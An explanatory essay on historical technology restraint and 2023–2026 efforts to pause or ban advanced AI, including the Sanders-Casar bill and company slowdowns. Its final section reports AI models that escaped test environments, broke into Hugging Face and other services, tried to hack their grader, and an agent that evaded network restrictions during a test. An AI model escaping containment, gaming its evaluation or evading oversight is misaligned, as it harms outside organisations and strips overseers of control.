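The United States unilaterally stopped making biological weapons and was no weaker for it, even though the Soviet Union, its main rival, went on to make them on an enormous scale. Soviet bombers could not have delivered the germs to any part of the United States except Alaska, so the likely targets were in Europe and China. The case therefore weakens the premise that whoever stops falls behind, at least for a country with another way to deter an attack.

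One of the main parties to the Biological Weapons Convention broke it for about two decades, which supports the premise that no one can make everyone stop. But the treaty had no inspectors, so the violation is weaker evidence about treaties that do. Negotiators spent more than six years on a plan for inspections, but the United States rejected it in 2001, partly to protect the trade secrets of its drug and biotechnology companies, an objection Joy had foreseen. Khotcholava (2026), in *Strengthening the Biological Weapons Convention to address the biothreat spectrum*, was still discussing how to strengthen the treaty, including against the misuse of AI.

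The Soviet case also tests Joy's hope that insiders would report forbidden work. According to the Federation of American Scientists, between 1,000 and 2,000 of Biopreparat's scientists were experts on deadly pathogens. If 1,000 of them worked there for 15 years before Pasechnik left, the chance that a given scientist would expose the program in a given year was about one in 15,000. At that rate, a secret team of 50 would have roughly a one in 300 chance of exposure each year. Insiders in a freer country would presumably talk more readily, but the Soviet case shows that a government able to threaten its scientists can keep a large program secret.

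### The gene-splicing pause of 1974

Biologists in the West were worrying about accidents with genetic engineering while the Soviet Union was planning to use it for weapons. Gene splicing, or recombinant DNA technology, means joining DNA from different organisms and putting it into a cell that copies it. In 1971 the Stanford biochemist Paul Berg planned to take DNA from a monkey virus that causes tumors in rodents and put it into a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Colleagues asked what would happen if the bacterium escaped, and he postponed the experiment.

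In July 1974 Berg and ten other scientists published a letter asking researchers everywhere to hold off on experiments that gave bacteria new toxins or new antibiotic resistance, or that joined DNA from animal viruses to DNA that copies itself inside bacteria. The signers included Stanley Cohen and Herbert Boyer, who had invented the most practical method of gene splicing. Stanford applied for a patent on it that November, during the pause, and the patent eventually earned about $255 million. So at least two signers came from laboratories with a lot to gain, but a few months' delay did not threaten the patent.

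The pause lasted about seven months, and no violation has come to light. Few laboratories could do the work, and most depended on government grants. A scientist who cheated would have had to keep the results secret, which would have removed most of the reason to do the experiment. Because everyone stopped together, no one lost credit to a rival by pausing.

These pressures worked only on people who wanted to publish. They did not constrain Biopreparat, and the organizers of the conference that followed deliberately left biological weapons off the agenda.

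### From Asilomar to an industry

About 140 scientists, along with some lawyers and journalists, met at Asilomar in February 1975. They disagreed about how dangerous the experiments were. James Watson, who had signed the 1974 letter, now wanted to end the pause. But most accepted that nobody yet knew the danger, and this was enough for them to agree on rules.

The rules matched the precautions to the estimated risk. Experiments that seemed harmless needed only ordinary care, while riskier ones needed sealed laboratories and weakened bacteria that could not survive outside them. The scientists agreed not to do the most dangerous experiments for the time being. In June 1976 the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which paid for much of the research, made these recommendations a condition of its grants. Companies could ignore them, though most said they would comply.

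Boyer had co-founded one of those companies, Genentech, two months earlier. Three teams were soon racing to make bacteria produce human insulin, and the race strained the rules. In 1977 researchers at the University of California, San Francisco, used a carrier molecule that the NIH had not yet certified, then destroyed the results and started again. A Harvard team had to take its experiment to a high-security laboratory at Porton Down, Britain's germ warfare research center, because the rules treated natural human genes as risky. Genentech and its partners won in 1978 with a gene they had assembled from chemicals, which the rules did not cover. The insulin went on sale in the United States after regulators approved it in 1982.

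By then the NIH had relaxed most of its rules, because tests had found the weakened bacteria much safer than people had feared. Researchers therefore lost little by pausing and gained time to learn. The pause weakens the premise that no one can make everyone stop, since everyone working openly stopped after 11 scientists signed a letter calling for it. But the scientists were not giving up a profitable technology, because there were no products to sell in 1974 and they always meant to resume.

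Blue and Hogan (2024) find that the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, followed the same sequence: an invitation-only conference, a set of principles and then a call for a temporary pause. They criticize the institute for copying problematic features of the Asilomar model. One difficulty with leaving the rules to experts is that they want to do the research. In 1975 that may have helped, because biologists could accept rules that let them go back to work, but it also makes Asilomar a better model for a short pause than for a permanent halt.

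### Human cloning

In February 1997 Scottish researchers announced the birth of Dolly, a sheep they had cloned from an adult's cell. She was the only lamb born from 277 attempts. Within a year, 19 European countries had signed an agreement against cloning human beings. The United Nations then spent four years trying to write a worldwide treaty, but failed because governments could not agree on whether to also ban cloning embryos for medical research. In 2005 it adopted a non-binding declaration instead.

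Even so, nobody has demonstrably cloned a child. Clonaid, a company linked to a religious sect, claimed to have done so in December 2002 but never let outsiders test the baby. Technical difficulty is no longer the only obstacle. In January 2018 Chinese scientists reported the birth of two cloned monkeys from 79 transferred embryos, and companies clone pet dogs for about $50,000 each.

Grace (2022), in *Let's think about slowing down AI*, uses human cloning and genetic engineering as examples of restraint without explicit coordination between countries. She argues that countries barely pursue them even though doing so would make those countries more competitive. But a child takes about 20 years to grow up, and a government that discounts the future heavily would give such a distant benefit little weight. The harm, in failed pregnancies and sick babies, would come first. AI, by contrast, brings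 profits now, and the feared disaster would come later.

A cloning clinic would also have few customers. Infertile couples can already use in vitro fertilization (IVF) or donated eggs and sperm, and almost every expert agrees that trying to clone a person would be dangerous for the child. The case weakens the premise that a more capable technology makes money, because human cloning is possible in principle but hardly anyone stands to profit from it.

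### The gene-edited children of 2018

Heritable gene editing changes the DNA of an embryo, egg or sperm, so that the child can pass the change on. In November 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced that twin girls had been born from embryos he had edited. Because their father carried HIV, he had tried to disable the gene for a protein that the virus uses to enter cells. Doctors could already prevent a father from infecting his children by washing the sperm, so the girls bore the risks of editing for very little benefit.

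Scientists condemned the experiment almost at once, and more than 100 Chinese researchers signed a statement calling it crazy. A third edited child was born the following year. In December 2019 a court in Shenzhen sentenced He Jiankui to three years in prison and fined him 3 million yuan, after finding that he and his colleagues had forged ethical review documents.

Like the Soviet program, the experiment stayed secret until an insider spoke, though this insider wanted fame. Several American scientists had known or suspected what He was planning, but none raised a public alarm. An edited embryo looks like any other, and a fertility clinic can make one with ordinary equipment, so inspectors would have had almost nothing to look for. The punishment may still have deterred others. Soon after the announcement, a clinic in Dubai wrote to He asking for training in embryo editing, which suggests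 that some businesses saw a market.

The market for embryo editing is small partly because testing embryos is a cheaper substitute. If each parent carries one copy of a faulty gene that causes disease only when a child inherits two, each embryo has a one in four chance of inheriting the disease. With five embryos, the chance that all of them have it is about one in 1,000, so a clinic can nearly always find a healthy one by testing. Editing has a clear advantage only for the few couples who can't produce a healthy embryo, or for parents who want to add a trait that neither of them has.

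The second group could be much larger, and investors have begun to show interest. In 2025 an American company called Preventive announced it had raised about $30 million to study whether embryo editing can be made safe. Its backers include Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, and Brian Armstrong, who runs the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase. The Wall Street Journal reported that Preventive had considered working in the United Arab Emirates because American law prevents regulators from reviewing a trial. Another start-up, Manhattan Genomics, also hoped to correct disease genes in embryos. In May 2025, three organizations representing gene-therapy researchers and companies had called for a ten-year international moratorium.

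Vinge would have predicted Preventive's interest in the Emirates, since a ban in one country gives an ambitious company a reason to move. The restraint has lasted while few people expected to profit from breaking it, and strong commercial incentives have not yet tested it.

### Whether these cases are typical

The table sets out four conditions that could explain why people held back.

| | Biological weapons | Gene splicing, 1974–75 | Human cloning | Heritable gene editing |
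|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Private gain from continuing** | Little, except for weapons scientists | Scientific credit, with profits years away | Little | Little so far, but investors are interested |
| **Ease of seeing a breach** | Very low | High in open research, low in secret work | Low until someone announces a birth | Low until someone announces a birth |
| **Expert agreement on harm** | Broad | Divided, but most agreed that the risk was unknown | Nearly complete | Broad for now, divided about the future |
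| **Substitutes** | Nuclear weapons | Weakened bacteria, later synthetic genes | IVF and donors | Embryo testing |

Violations were hard to detect in almost every case, so fear of inspectors can't explain much of the restraint. Small gains and good substitutes explain more of it. These successes would therefore be hard to repeat with AI, unless inspection could restrain AI research as weak incentives restrained biology.

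Biological weapons, gene splicing and human cloning all come from biology, and people who favor restraint like to cite them. In *Paths Untaken*, a 2022 essay on Verfassungsblog, the legal scholar Matthijs Maas lists technologies from other fields that governments abandoned, including nuclear-powered aircraft, radiological weapons and weather control. He adds that states gave up most of the 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programs they had started or considered. In a later forum comment, he said his list had about 160 candidates, many of which still needed investigation.

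Maas thinks this probably undercounts restraint, because people remember weapons that exist more easily than ones nobody built, and may assume that an abandoned technology never worked. It is just as easy to overcount restraint by including technologies that were abandoned for practical reasons. Maas suggests that American drivers turned away from electric cars in the early 20th century because gasoline cars seemed more masculine, but gasoline cars could also travel farther and refuel faster. He also includes DARPA's decision to end its program to develop thinking machines, which had disappointed its funders. Cases like these do not count against the economic argument, which concerns only technologies that people expect to be profitable.

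AI Impacts, the group Grace works with, uses a stricter test. Its *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* looks for cases in which someone expected to gain substantially from a technology but held back because of the harm to others. The group has investigated only three of the cases in its *Incentivized technologies not pursued*. It estimates that countries resisting nuclear power gave up between $1 billion and $10 billion a year. For geoengineering, deliberate intervention in the climate, its estimate is $1 trillion to $10 trillion a year by mid-century. It puts a similar total value on vaccine trials that would have deliberately infected volunteers and could have shortened the COVID-19 pandemic.

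Biological weapons and human genetic engineering appear on the same page only as plausible cases that nobody there has investigated.

The trillion-dollar figures are weaker evidence that people can resist enormous incentives than they appear, because most of that value would have gone to the public. A drug company that ran a faster trial would have earned only a small part of what the world saved, and no firm can charge everyone on Earth for a cooler climate. Nuclear power is the better comparison with AI because companies could sell the electricity, and countries differed in how far they held back from it.

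Neither list shows how often restraint succeeds, because both were compiled by looking for successes. Failures are also easy to find. In 1899, when bombing from the air was still impractical, governments agreed not to drop explosives from balloons for five years. By 1907 aircraft were becoming useful, and several major powers refused to renew the agreement. Both sides bombed cities in the First World War.

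### Why AI may be harder to restrain

Maas himself warns against too much optimism. In his essay, he identifies features that helped people hold back from other technologies: a long period of development without profitable products, a single institution in charge, and public aversion. He considers all of them weak or absent in AI. A nuclear-powered aircraft earns nothing until it flies, but AI companies can use revenue from each model to develop the next.

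The difference is larger because AI has so many uses. A country can ban human cloning and keep the rest of its medicine, and the line between cloning a dog and cloning a child is clear. AI models improve by degrees, and the same model may write software, design drugs and plan a military campaign. A substitute would have to do all of this nearly as well. *Close the Gates* (2023), an essay in favor of limiting AI capabilities, claims that people can get nearly all the benefits from systems below the limit. If so, a ban on superintelligence would be more like a ban on human cloning than a ban on medicine. But the companies that expect to profit most from systems above the limit have little reason to accept that claim.

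The profits at stake in AI are also far larger than they were in gene splicing. Genentech raised $35 million when it went public in 1980, while investors in 2026 valued one AI company at more than a trillion dollars. Grace objects that people too often treat any economic incentive as unlimited. Alexander Fleming noticed in 1928 that a mold killed bacteria, but nobody seriously tried to turn it into a drug until 1939, although bacterial infections were killing about 300,000 Americans a year.

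The two-firm example gives a rough idea of how much difference larger profits make. With the original payoffs, a joint pause became stable once the firms put the risk of disaster above 2%. If every payoff except the disaster were ten times as large, they would have to put the risk above 20% for the pause to be stable.

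## From the 2023 pause letter to bills banning superintelligence

In March 2023, eight days after OpenAI released GPT-4, the Future of Life Institute published an open letter called "Pause Giant AI Experiments". Its signers asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. To show that a pause was possible, they listed technologies that society had already held back from. Human cloning and heritable gene editing again appeared among these precedents.

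### The six-month pause that no company took

More than 30,000 people eventually signed the letter. They included Elon Musk; Yoshua Bengio, who shared computer science's highest award for his work on neural networks; and Stuart Russell, co-author of the field's standard textbook. Support from such senior researchers was a considerable change from 2000, when Joy had found little support among his peers.

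The signers wanted to pause only the race to build ever larger and less predictable models, not AI development in general. They wanted laboratories to use the pause to agree on safety rules that outside experts would audit. The pause had to be public and verifiable and include all the key developers. If the laboratories did not agree to it quickly, the signers wanted governments to impose a moratorium.

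A government moratorium would have dealt with competition among American firms but not with foreign competition, which several critics raised as a concern. Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, opposed the pause because he thought it would simply benefit China. Bill Gates told Reuters that he did not understand who could stop or whether every country would agree to stop. Andrew Ng, who had been on the AAAI panel, wrote that only governments could realistically stop every team, and that it would be terrible policy for them to do so.

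Ng and the signers therefore agreed that a pause might need governments but disagreed about whether governments should be involved. Schmidt's objection depends on the size of the lead. If a rival is a year behind, a six-month pause shrinks the lead by at most half, and by less if the rival learns partly by copying.

None of the leading laboratories announced a pause. Sam Altman said in April that OpenAI was not training GPT-5 and would not for some time, but he thought the letter lacked technical detail about where a pause was needed. Google was already training its next model, Gemini, and released it that December. Two weeks before the letter appeared, Musk had registered a new AI company, xAI, which released its first model in November.

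When the six months ended, the institute's president, Max Tegmark, told The Guardian that many corporate leaders privately wanted a pause but felt trapped in a race, so none could pause alone. By his account, the executives were making the economic argument themselves. This is weak evidence that they would have accepted a compulsory pause, because they could tell a critic they would stop if others did without committing to anything. In May 2023 the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a one-sentence statement that called reducing the risk of extinction from AI a global priority but did not call for a halt.

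### From a pause to a prohibition

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a second, much shorter text, the "Statement on Superintelligence". Its signers called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there was strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it could be done "safely and controllably". More than 100,000 people signed, including Bengio, the neural network pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, Barack Obama's former national security adviser Susan Rice, and Donald Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon.

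Unlike the letter, which would have stopped the next product, the statement concerned a machine that nobody had built, so companies could keep selling and improving AI up to some unspecified limit. This is close to the narrow treaty that Katzke and Futerman prefer. But the prohibition could last much longer than six months, because scientists would have to agree that a machine was safe before anyone had built one. They could study weaker systems, as biologists tested weakened bacteria after Asilomar, but if the dangerous abilities appear only in stronger systems, they might never agree.

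The condition about public support was also new. Joy had wanted humanity to agree on its goals first, and de Garis had asked his audiences to vote, but neither had made a vote the condition for going ahead.

In March 2026 Bernie Sanders, an independent U.S. senator from Vermont, introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), a bill to stop the construction of new data centers until Congress had passed a law protecting the public from AI. Its opening findings cite both the 2023 letter and the 2025 statement. Companies could have kept training models in their existing data centers, so the bill would have limited the growth of hardware, somewhat like the limit Berglas had proposed.

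On September 3, 2026, after a summer in which AI models had escaped from tests and broken into other companies' computers, Sanders expanded his demands to an immediate pause on advanced AI and a permanent ban on superintelligence. He posted them in a message headed "Pause AI Development NOW", as reported in Tech Times UK's *Bernie Sanders Wants to 'Pause AI Development NOW'* (2026). The same day, he and Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman from Texas, announced a bill to do both. In the announcement, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence* (Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders), they reminded OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta that each had promised to stop or pause if its technology advanced faster than its safeguards.

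### What the Sanders-Casar bill would forbid

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act has two main parts, a permanent ban and a temporary pause. The ban covers any system that exceeds human cognitive performance in most domains, or that can plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity, including by overthrowing the federal government. The second definition, which describes AI takeover, would apply even to a system that was worse than people at many things but good enough at seizing power.

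The sponsors, Sanders and Casar, narrowed their first definition within three weeks. Their one-page summary from the day of the announcement, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, included any system that could "match or exceed" people across a broad range of tasks. That could plausibly have covered models already on sale. The bill itself, released on September 23, covered only systems that exceed people across most domains, according to the press release that the Orlando Advocate reprinted as *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*.

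The ban also covers any system with a "superintelligence precursor characteristic", meaning any of six traits that could lead to superintelligence. These include the ability to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, deceive humans and modify its own functions, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). HK01's *美國民主黨擬推法案永久禁超級AI 違規比照核武級可囚20年*, a Hong Kong news report, adds evading shutdown commands and carrying out unauthorized cyberattacks.

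*Bernie Sanders' 'superintelligence' ban would criminalize today's AI* (2026), an article in the libertarian magazine Reason, argues that the bill would outlaw the models companies already use. The first trait on the bill's list is the capacity "to automate or greatly accelerate" AI research, and the sponsors warned in their press release that existing models can automate such research. The bill would forbid anyone to develop, possess, fund or deploy a system with this trait, even inside a company.

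Reason is right to criticize the bill's wording, because "could lead to" is loose enough that an official could apply it to almost any good model or to none, depending on whether the official was hostile or friendly. Its complaint that the bill punishes systems for what they could do, instead of for harm they have done, is weaker, because Bostrom's reason for acting before an existential disaster applies here too.

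On a podcast in November, Casar suggested a smaller alternative, a "skinny bill" against recursive self-improvement (the loop Good had described), which he said might win Republican votes. This is close to Kurzweil's fine-grained relinquishment and has the same difficulty when applied to AI, because the banned feature is valuable. A laboratory whose models speed up its research gets its next product sooner. It would also be hard to define what is banned, since a model that writes half of a laboratory's code is already helping to build its successor. Reason points out that the full bill uses the term "recursive self-improvement" only once and never defines it.

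The pause would cover every "advanced" system, which Stan (2026), in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*, describes as one trained with at least 10²⁵ (ten trillion trillion) operations. An inspector can estimate that number from a company's chips and electricity use, whereas Kurzweil had found the letter's threshold, "more powerful than GPT-4", too vague. The research group Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4 was trained with about twice as many operations as the bill's minimum, so the bill would cover GPT-4, which the letter exempted.

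By 2026 the threshold was far below the computing power used for the most advanced models. If each chip performs 500 trillion useful operations a second, the 100,000 chips that Fithian thinks OpenAI used for GPT-6 Astra would cross the threshold in a little over two days, and 2,000 chips would take about four months. The proposed secretary of AI could adjust the threshold every year. A low threshold makes it harder to get close to building a dangerous model unnoticed, but inspectors would have to watch many more companies than the few developing the most advanced models.

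During the pause, nobody could train, modify or fine-tune a covered system, or deploy an unreleased one, according to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*. Taken literally, this would stop a company from retraining a released model to fix a dangerous flaw.

The pause would last until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had issued safety rules. With no fixed end date, its length would depend largely on the people who control appointments. A president who disliked the pause would have good reason to hire quickly, but a Senate that liked it could prolong it by delaying confirmations. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which Congress created in July 2010, opened a year later but waited two more years for the Senate to confirm a director.

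Afterward, companies would need a federal charter to build or sell advanced AI, and approval before releasing each model. The Tom's Guide article *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US* adds that the department could order a dangerous system disabled or taken offline.

Executives and other decision-makers who recklessly broke the law could go to prison for up to 20 years, a penalty the sponsors compare to those for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Ordinary employees could be barred from the industry for ten years. A company could lose its charter and assets and be dissolved. The prison terms matter because fines have little effect on companies this large. A billion-dollar fine would take a thousandth of the value of a trillion-dollar company, and shareholders would bear the loss, but executives would have to serve prison sentences themselves.

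Neither version of the bill has become law. The Senate version, S. 5493, went to the Committee on Commerce, Science, and Transportation, and the House version, H.R. 10538, went to the Committee on Oversight and Government Reform. On December 2, 2026, Sanders was still asking the Senate to act and called AI a "national emergency" (Phillips, 2026, *Call Me A Radical*). Bills lapse at the end of a Congress, so the sponsors will have to reintroduce them after the new Congress meets in January 2027.

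### Whether to stop now, later or not at all

Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who works at Anthropic, examines the case for slowing down in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* (2026), which he wrote in a personal capacity. He starts by arguing that if each new generation of AI takes a certain amount of safety work to build without disaster, and developers don't allow enough time for that work, they fail. AI models can do much of the work, but they need time too.

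He thinks opponents of restraint often avoid this point. If they admit that in some realistic cases humanity survives only by slowing down a great deal, then in those cases, he writes, "our plan is to die". This criticism is fair to someone who grants the danger and says only that stopping is impractical, but less fair to someone like More, who thought that trying to stop would make disaster more likely.

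Carlsmith mainly wants people to build the ability to stop AI development if the evidence gets worse, and doesn't ask for an immediate halt. He thinks political will could change dramatically as AI transforms the world, and that governments have real leverage because AI depends on large numbers of chips from a very specific supply chain. He is fairly pessimistic about regulation within one country and more pessimistic about agreements between countries.

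One difficulty he raises had not come up in the earlier debates. He distinguishes "red-lighting", which means stopping further progress, from "green-lighting", which means approving the next step once it is safe. Inspectors can enforce a red light by looking at chips. To give a green light, officials from several countries would have to understand how a new model works, and they might learn how to build it. Rivals could therefore gain the leader's methods through an agreement meant to slow the race, unless spies had already stolen them. Governments could postpone this problem by agreeing only on red lights, but that helps only if the red light holds for a long time.

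He also worries that restraint can do harm. An international body strong enough to stop everyone else could control the world's only advanced AI project, and democracies that slowed down unwisely could fall behind authoritarian governments. A badly designed pause might also provoke a backlash without making anyone safer.

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel raised a sharper objection after Sanders quoted him in the September post. Patel replied that "pausing right now would increase the risk of AI takeover", and asked, "Pause to do what?" He would support a pause to make sure models about to start an intelligence explosion were well monitored, had the right goals and could pass those goals on to their successors. He doubted that the world could sustain a pause begun earlier, and pointed out that computing infrastructure would keep accumulating.

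Some of Grace's readers had raised the same worry, that AI would jump ahead when a slowdown ended and people would miss the smaller steps they could have learned from. This objection applies to a pause that covers only training. Sanders's data center bill would limit the accumulation, as would the plan to make chips that can't train models, so anyone who accepts Patel's point has a reason to want hardware limits too.

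Patel's point about timing is harder to answer. Suppose the public will accept only one year of pause, now or later. If AI models double the output of safety researchers today but will triple it in two years, the later year is worth 50% more. But waiting works only if somebody recognizes the right moment and can still stop. With these numbers, the chance of that must be above two in three for waiting to be better. Companies will also have more money and more customers by then, which would make stopping harder. De Garis's advice to postpone the decision had the same flaw.

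In *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can* (2026), Andrea Miotti, founder of the campaign group ControlAI, urges governments to act now instead of waiting for "another warning shot". *A Narrow Path*, a plan he published with colleagues in 2024, proposed preventing superintelligence for 20 years. The plan would also ban AI that can improve other AI at machine speed or break out of its confinement, much as the bill's list of precursors does.

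Miotti and Patel could agree about how dangerous superintelligence is and still disagree about when to stop. Patel expects a period, shortly before the intelligence explosion, when models are useful enough to help but not yet strong enough to take over. Miotti doesn't want to rely on anyone recognizing that period. Carlsmith's brakes would be useful in either case, because a pause next year or in three years would require inspectors, laws and some kind of understanding with China, all of which take time to arrange.

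### Which objections are old

Much of the opposition repeats objections Joy heard in 2000. Casar said that some critics, including people in the technology industry, opposed a mandatory American pause without an international agreement. Ralph Merkle had raised a similar objection about nanotechnology. It has some merit here, because the bill would have the United States stop first while directing it to seek agreements with other countries.

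How much that would matter depends again on the size of the American lead. ChinaTalk puts Chinese AI six to seven months behind. If Chinese companies kept their present speed during an American pause, they would catch up in about half a year. At half that speed, they would take about a year. If the new department took as long to open as the consumer bureau did, the pause could erase the whole lead. The bill's export controls on chips would slow Chinese companies further, so half speed may be the better guess.

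Kurzweil's argument about cancer patients has also returned. Supporters of superintelligence argue that it could cure diseases and end scarcity. Casar shares some of this hope but replies that his bill would not pause all AI. This reply works well for existing medical software but is weaker for cures that would require a more capable model.

A few critics still think superintelligence is not coming, so there is nothing to halt. According to Common Dreams, a progressive news site, the physicist Chanda Prescod-Weinstein said "There is no risk superintelligence is coming" and that the danger lay in the people who control the technology. Brown and Duguid had similar doubts about intelligent robots in 2000, but they had better grounds because AI could do very little then.

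The complaint that nobody can define what to stop has changed more than the others. The bill's critics can say exactly which products it would outlaw, and they object because people use those products and would lose them. The sponsors could meet part of that objection by redrafting the bill.

Patel's question about timing and Carlsmith's problem with green lights are new. Both assume that machines do a large share of the research, which Joy's critics did not have to consider. The worry about a jump after a pause is also fairly new. More feared tyranny from the police state that would enforce a ban, while the fear now is of tyranny by whoever runs the one permitted project.

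### Voters and the White House

In an AP-NORC poll published in October 2026, 64% of American adults, including majorities of both parties, said that AI was developing too fast. Only 8% said it was developing too slowly. Someone can want slower progress without supporting a ban or prison terms for engineers.

Majority support for slowing AI dates back to at least 2023. In a YouGov poll taken a few days after that year's letter, 69% of American adults supported a six-month pause on some kinds of AI development, but no law followed. Few people voted on the issue then, and agreeing with a pollster takes little commitment. By 2026 candidates were campaigning on AI. Sanders told the Senate that voters "in every part of this country" had responded well to promises to restrain it, though he is not a neutral judge. The issue also crosses party lines. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent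 AI* (2026) notes that he and Bannon agree in opposing data centers.

When the sponsors introduced the bill, the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) described it as unlikely to pass a Republican Congress, although employees of several leading AI companies had endorsed it. One of them, an engineer at Google DeepMind speaking for himself, said the most likely outcome of the current path was "an existential catastrophe for humanity". In November the Democrats won both chambers. The next day Yassamin Ansari, one of the bill's original supporters in the House, asked her party to make a pause and a ban top priorities from the first day.

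The new majority can hold hearings and schedule votes, but it can't pass a ban by itself. Most bills need 60 of the Senate's 100 votes, and overriding a presidential veto takes two thirds of each chamber. Some people who fear superintelligence don't support this bill. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI praised the sponsors for taking the danger seriously, then called for "a more measured approach".

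President Trump has said different things about regulating AI. At the United Nations in September, he opposed what he called a "globalist scheme to control" AI and said that whoever wins superintelligence wins. This assumes that the winner could control the machine, which Vinge did not assume. A week later Trump hosted the heads of six companies, who signed an accord on internal controls, outside auditors and oversight by their boards. Hindustan Times' *Trump's safety accord says it's 'super intelligence', not AI* reports that the accord is voluntary and sets no penalties, and that Trump said the companies "have to self-police". In early November he told reporters that he didn't mind guardrails as long as they didn't leave the United States far behind China. On November 19 he told foreign leaders that his government opposed "any form of robust regulation".

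These statements are consistent if "guardrails" means rules that companies choose for themselves. The economic argument is strongest when rules are voluntary in this way. In September, Trump also ordered federal agencies to call AI "super intelligence", so in official language a ban on superintelligence now sounds like a ban on the whole industry.

### Talks between Washington and Beijing

Sanders and Casar released their bill during a state visit by Xi Jinping, the Chinese president, and Sanders urged Trump to discuss a ban on superintelligence with Xi. Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee on China, asked for a smaller agreement, on "basic inspections and safety standards". The visit produced a regular dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting AI incidents.

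Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Trump said they had agreed that some "joint guardrails" were needed but gave no details, and China said in its account of the talks that AI should remain "always under human control". The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said that both leaders wanted humans involved in every military decision made with AI. Voice of America reported that no written statement from the talks included this.

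None of it limits what either country may build. The incident channel may still be the most useful result for a later pause, because the trust problem Katzke and Futerman describe starts when two governments learn about each other's accidents from spies. Fithian wants to move much faster, and in November he proposed that the United States stop training frontier models immediately and negotiate with China to make the halt international. Stopping first would give China an example to follow, but it would also let China wait to see how long American companies hold off.

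### How the demands changed

| | Scope | Duration | Enforcement | Support |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Joy, 2000** | Dangerous research in genetics, nanotechnology and robotics | No planned end | Inspections and a scientists' oath | Little among his peers |
| **Open letter, 2023** | Training models more powerful than GPT-4 | At least six months | Voluntary, then a government moratorium | Over 30,000 signatures, and 69% in one poll |
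| **Statement, 2025** | Superintelligence | Until scientists agree it is safe and the public accepts it | None specified | Over 100,000 signatures |
| **Sanders-Casar bill, 2026** | Superintelligence, its precursors and models above 10²⁵ operations | Permanent for the first two, until new rules exist for the third | Federal approval, prison, dissolution | Some lawmakers and AI employees, while 64% of adults find AI too fast |

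Joy had thought more about inspections abroad than about penalties at home. The bill, by contrast, gives American executives a strong reason to obey but leaves other countries to diplomacy, even though a domestic law can't remove foreign competition.

Joy also wanted to limit knowledge. The later proposals limit machines instead, which makes them much easier to enforce and less of a threat to free inquiry, but researchers could still publish better algorithms that would undermine a limit on chips.

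## AI companies that slowed their own work in 2026

The bills in Congress would compel companies to stop, but OpenAI and Anthropic each slowed some of their work in the second half of 2026 without a law requiring it. Most of their rivals carried on. The two companies' slowdowns are a fairly direct test of the claim that firms will continue regardless.

### The incidents behind the slowdowns

In July, AI models that OpenAI was testing broke out of a controlled environment and hacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data, and four other services, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* reports that over the next two months Anthropic, Meta and Google each disclosed that their own models had broken into outside organizations during tests.

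The Hugging Face incident hurt nobody and did little economic damage, but it alarmed Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic. In his September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, he pointed out that many copies of the model had worked together, attacked targets unrelated to their task and tried to hack the program that graded them. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group with the same faults could take over the internet. He was also worried because AI had been improving much faster since about the summer, mainly with the help of AI itself.

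Unlike earlier warnings, these incidents changed the companies' incentives. Vinge and Joy described a distant harm that would fall on everyone, so a single firm had little financial reason to prevent it. But a company whose model breaks into someone else's computers may face lawsuits, worried customers and regulators within weeks. Stopping to fix the problem is then normal business caution, as when a carmaker halts production over faulty brakes.

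### OpenAI's pauses

After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) for two weeks on the models it was preparing for release. It kept its largest planned run of this kind on hold for longer. Smaller experiments and work on products continued.

OpenAI said in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that its new security standards had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research". Monitoring continued to add roughly 20% to the computing power needed for the work it covered. The company restarted the large run on August 28. Four days later, it announced in *Path to Astra* (2026) that its next model, GPT-6 Astra, would soon be available.

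A second incident led to a broader pause. On September 20 an agent (a model that carries out tasks by itself) was supposed to look for information offline but got around the network restrictions and sent questions to an outside chatbot. An automatic safety switch failed, and staff stopped the test two and a half hours after the alert. According to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Pauses Training, Tool-Use Of Top AI Models*, OpenAI ended that training run, then paused all other training and evaluation of its most capable models and any use of them with tools. It set no date for resuming. Engineers first had to confirm that they had closed the gap, then attack the system themselves to look for others.

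On November 30, OpenAI co-founders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman wrote in the company's *People must remain in control of the future* that the September pause had come "at a real competitive cost to OpenAI". They gave no figure for this and did not say how long the pause had lasted.

The pause may have delayed sales, because on September 28 OpenAI also halted the rollout of a newer model, GPT-6.1 Astra, after its researchers raised safety concerns, according to KTVU. But *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) reports that shortly before the pause, demand for Astra was so high that OpenAI stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT Pro plan. A pause in training is cheaper for a company that is turning customers away, because it can earn money by serving them with its training chips, if it can switch the chips over.

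### Anthropic's six weeks

In August, Anthropic initially said that it would not have to pause work on its most capable models if it followed the safeguards in its own 186-page report, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that the company had once promised to pause training if its models became too capable for it to control, but withdrew that commitment in February.

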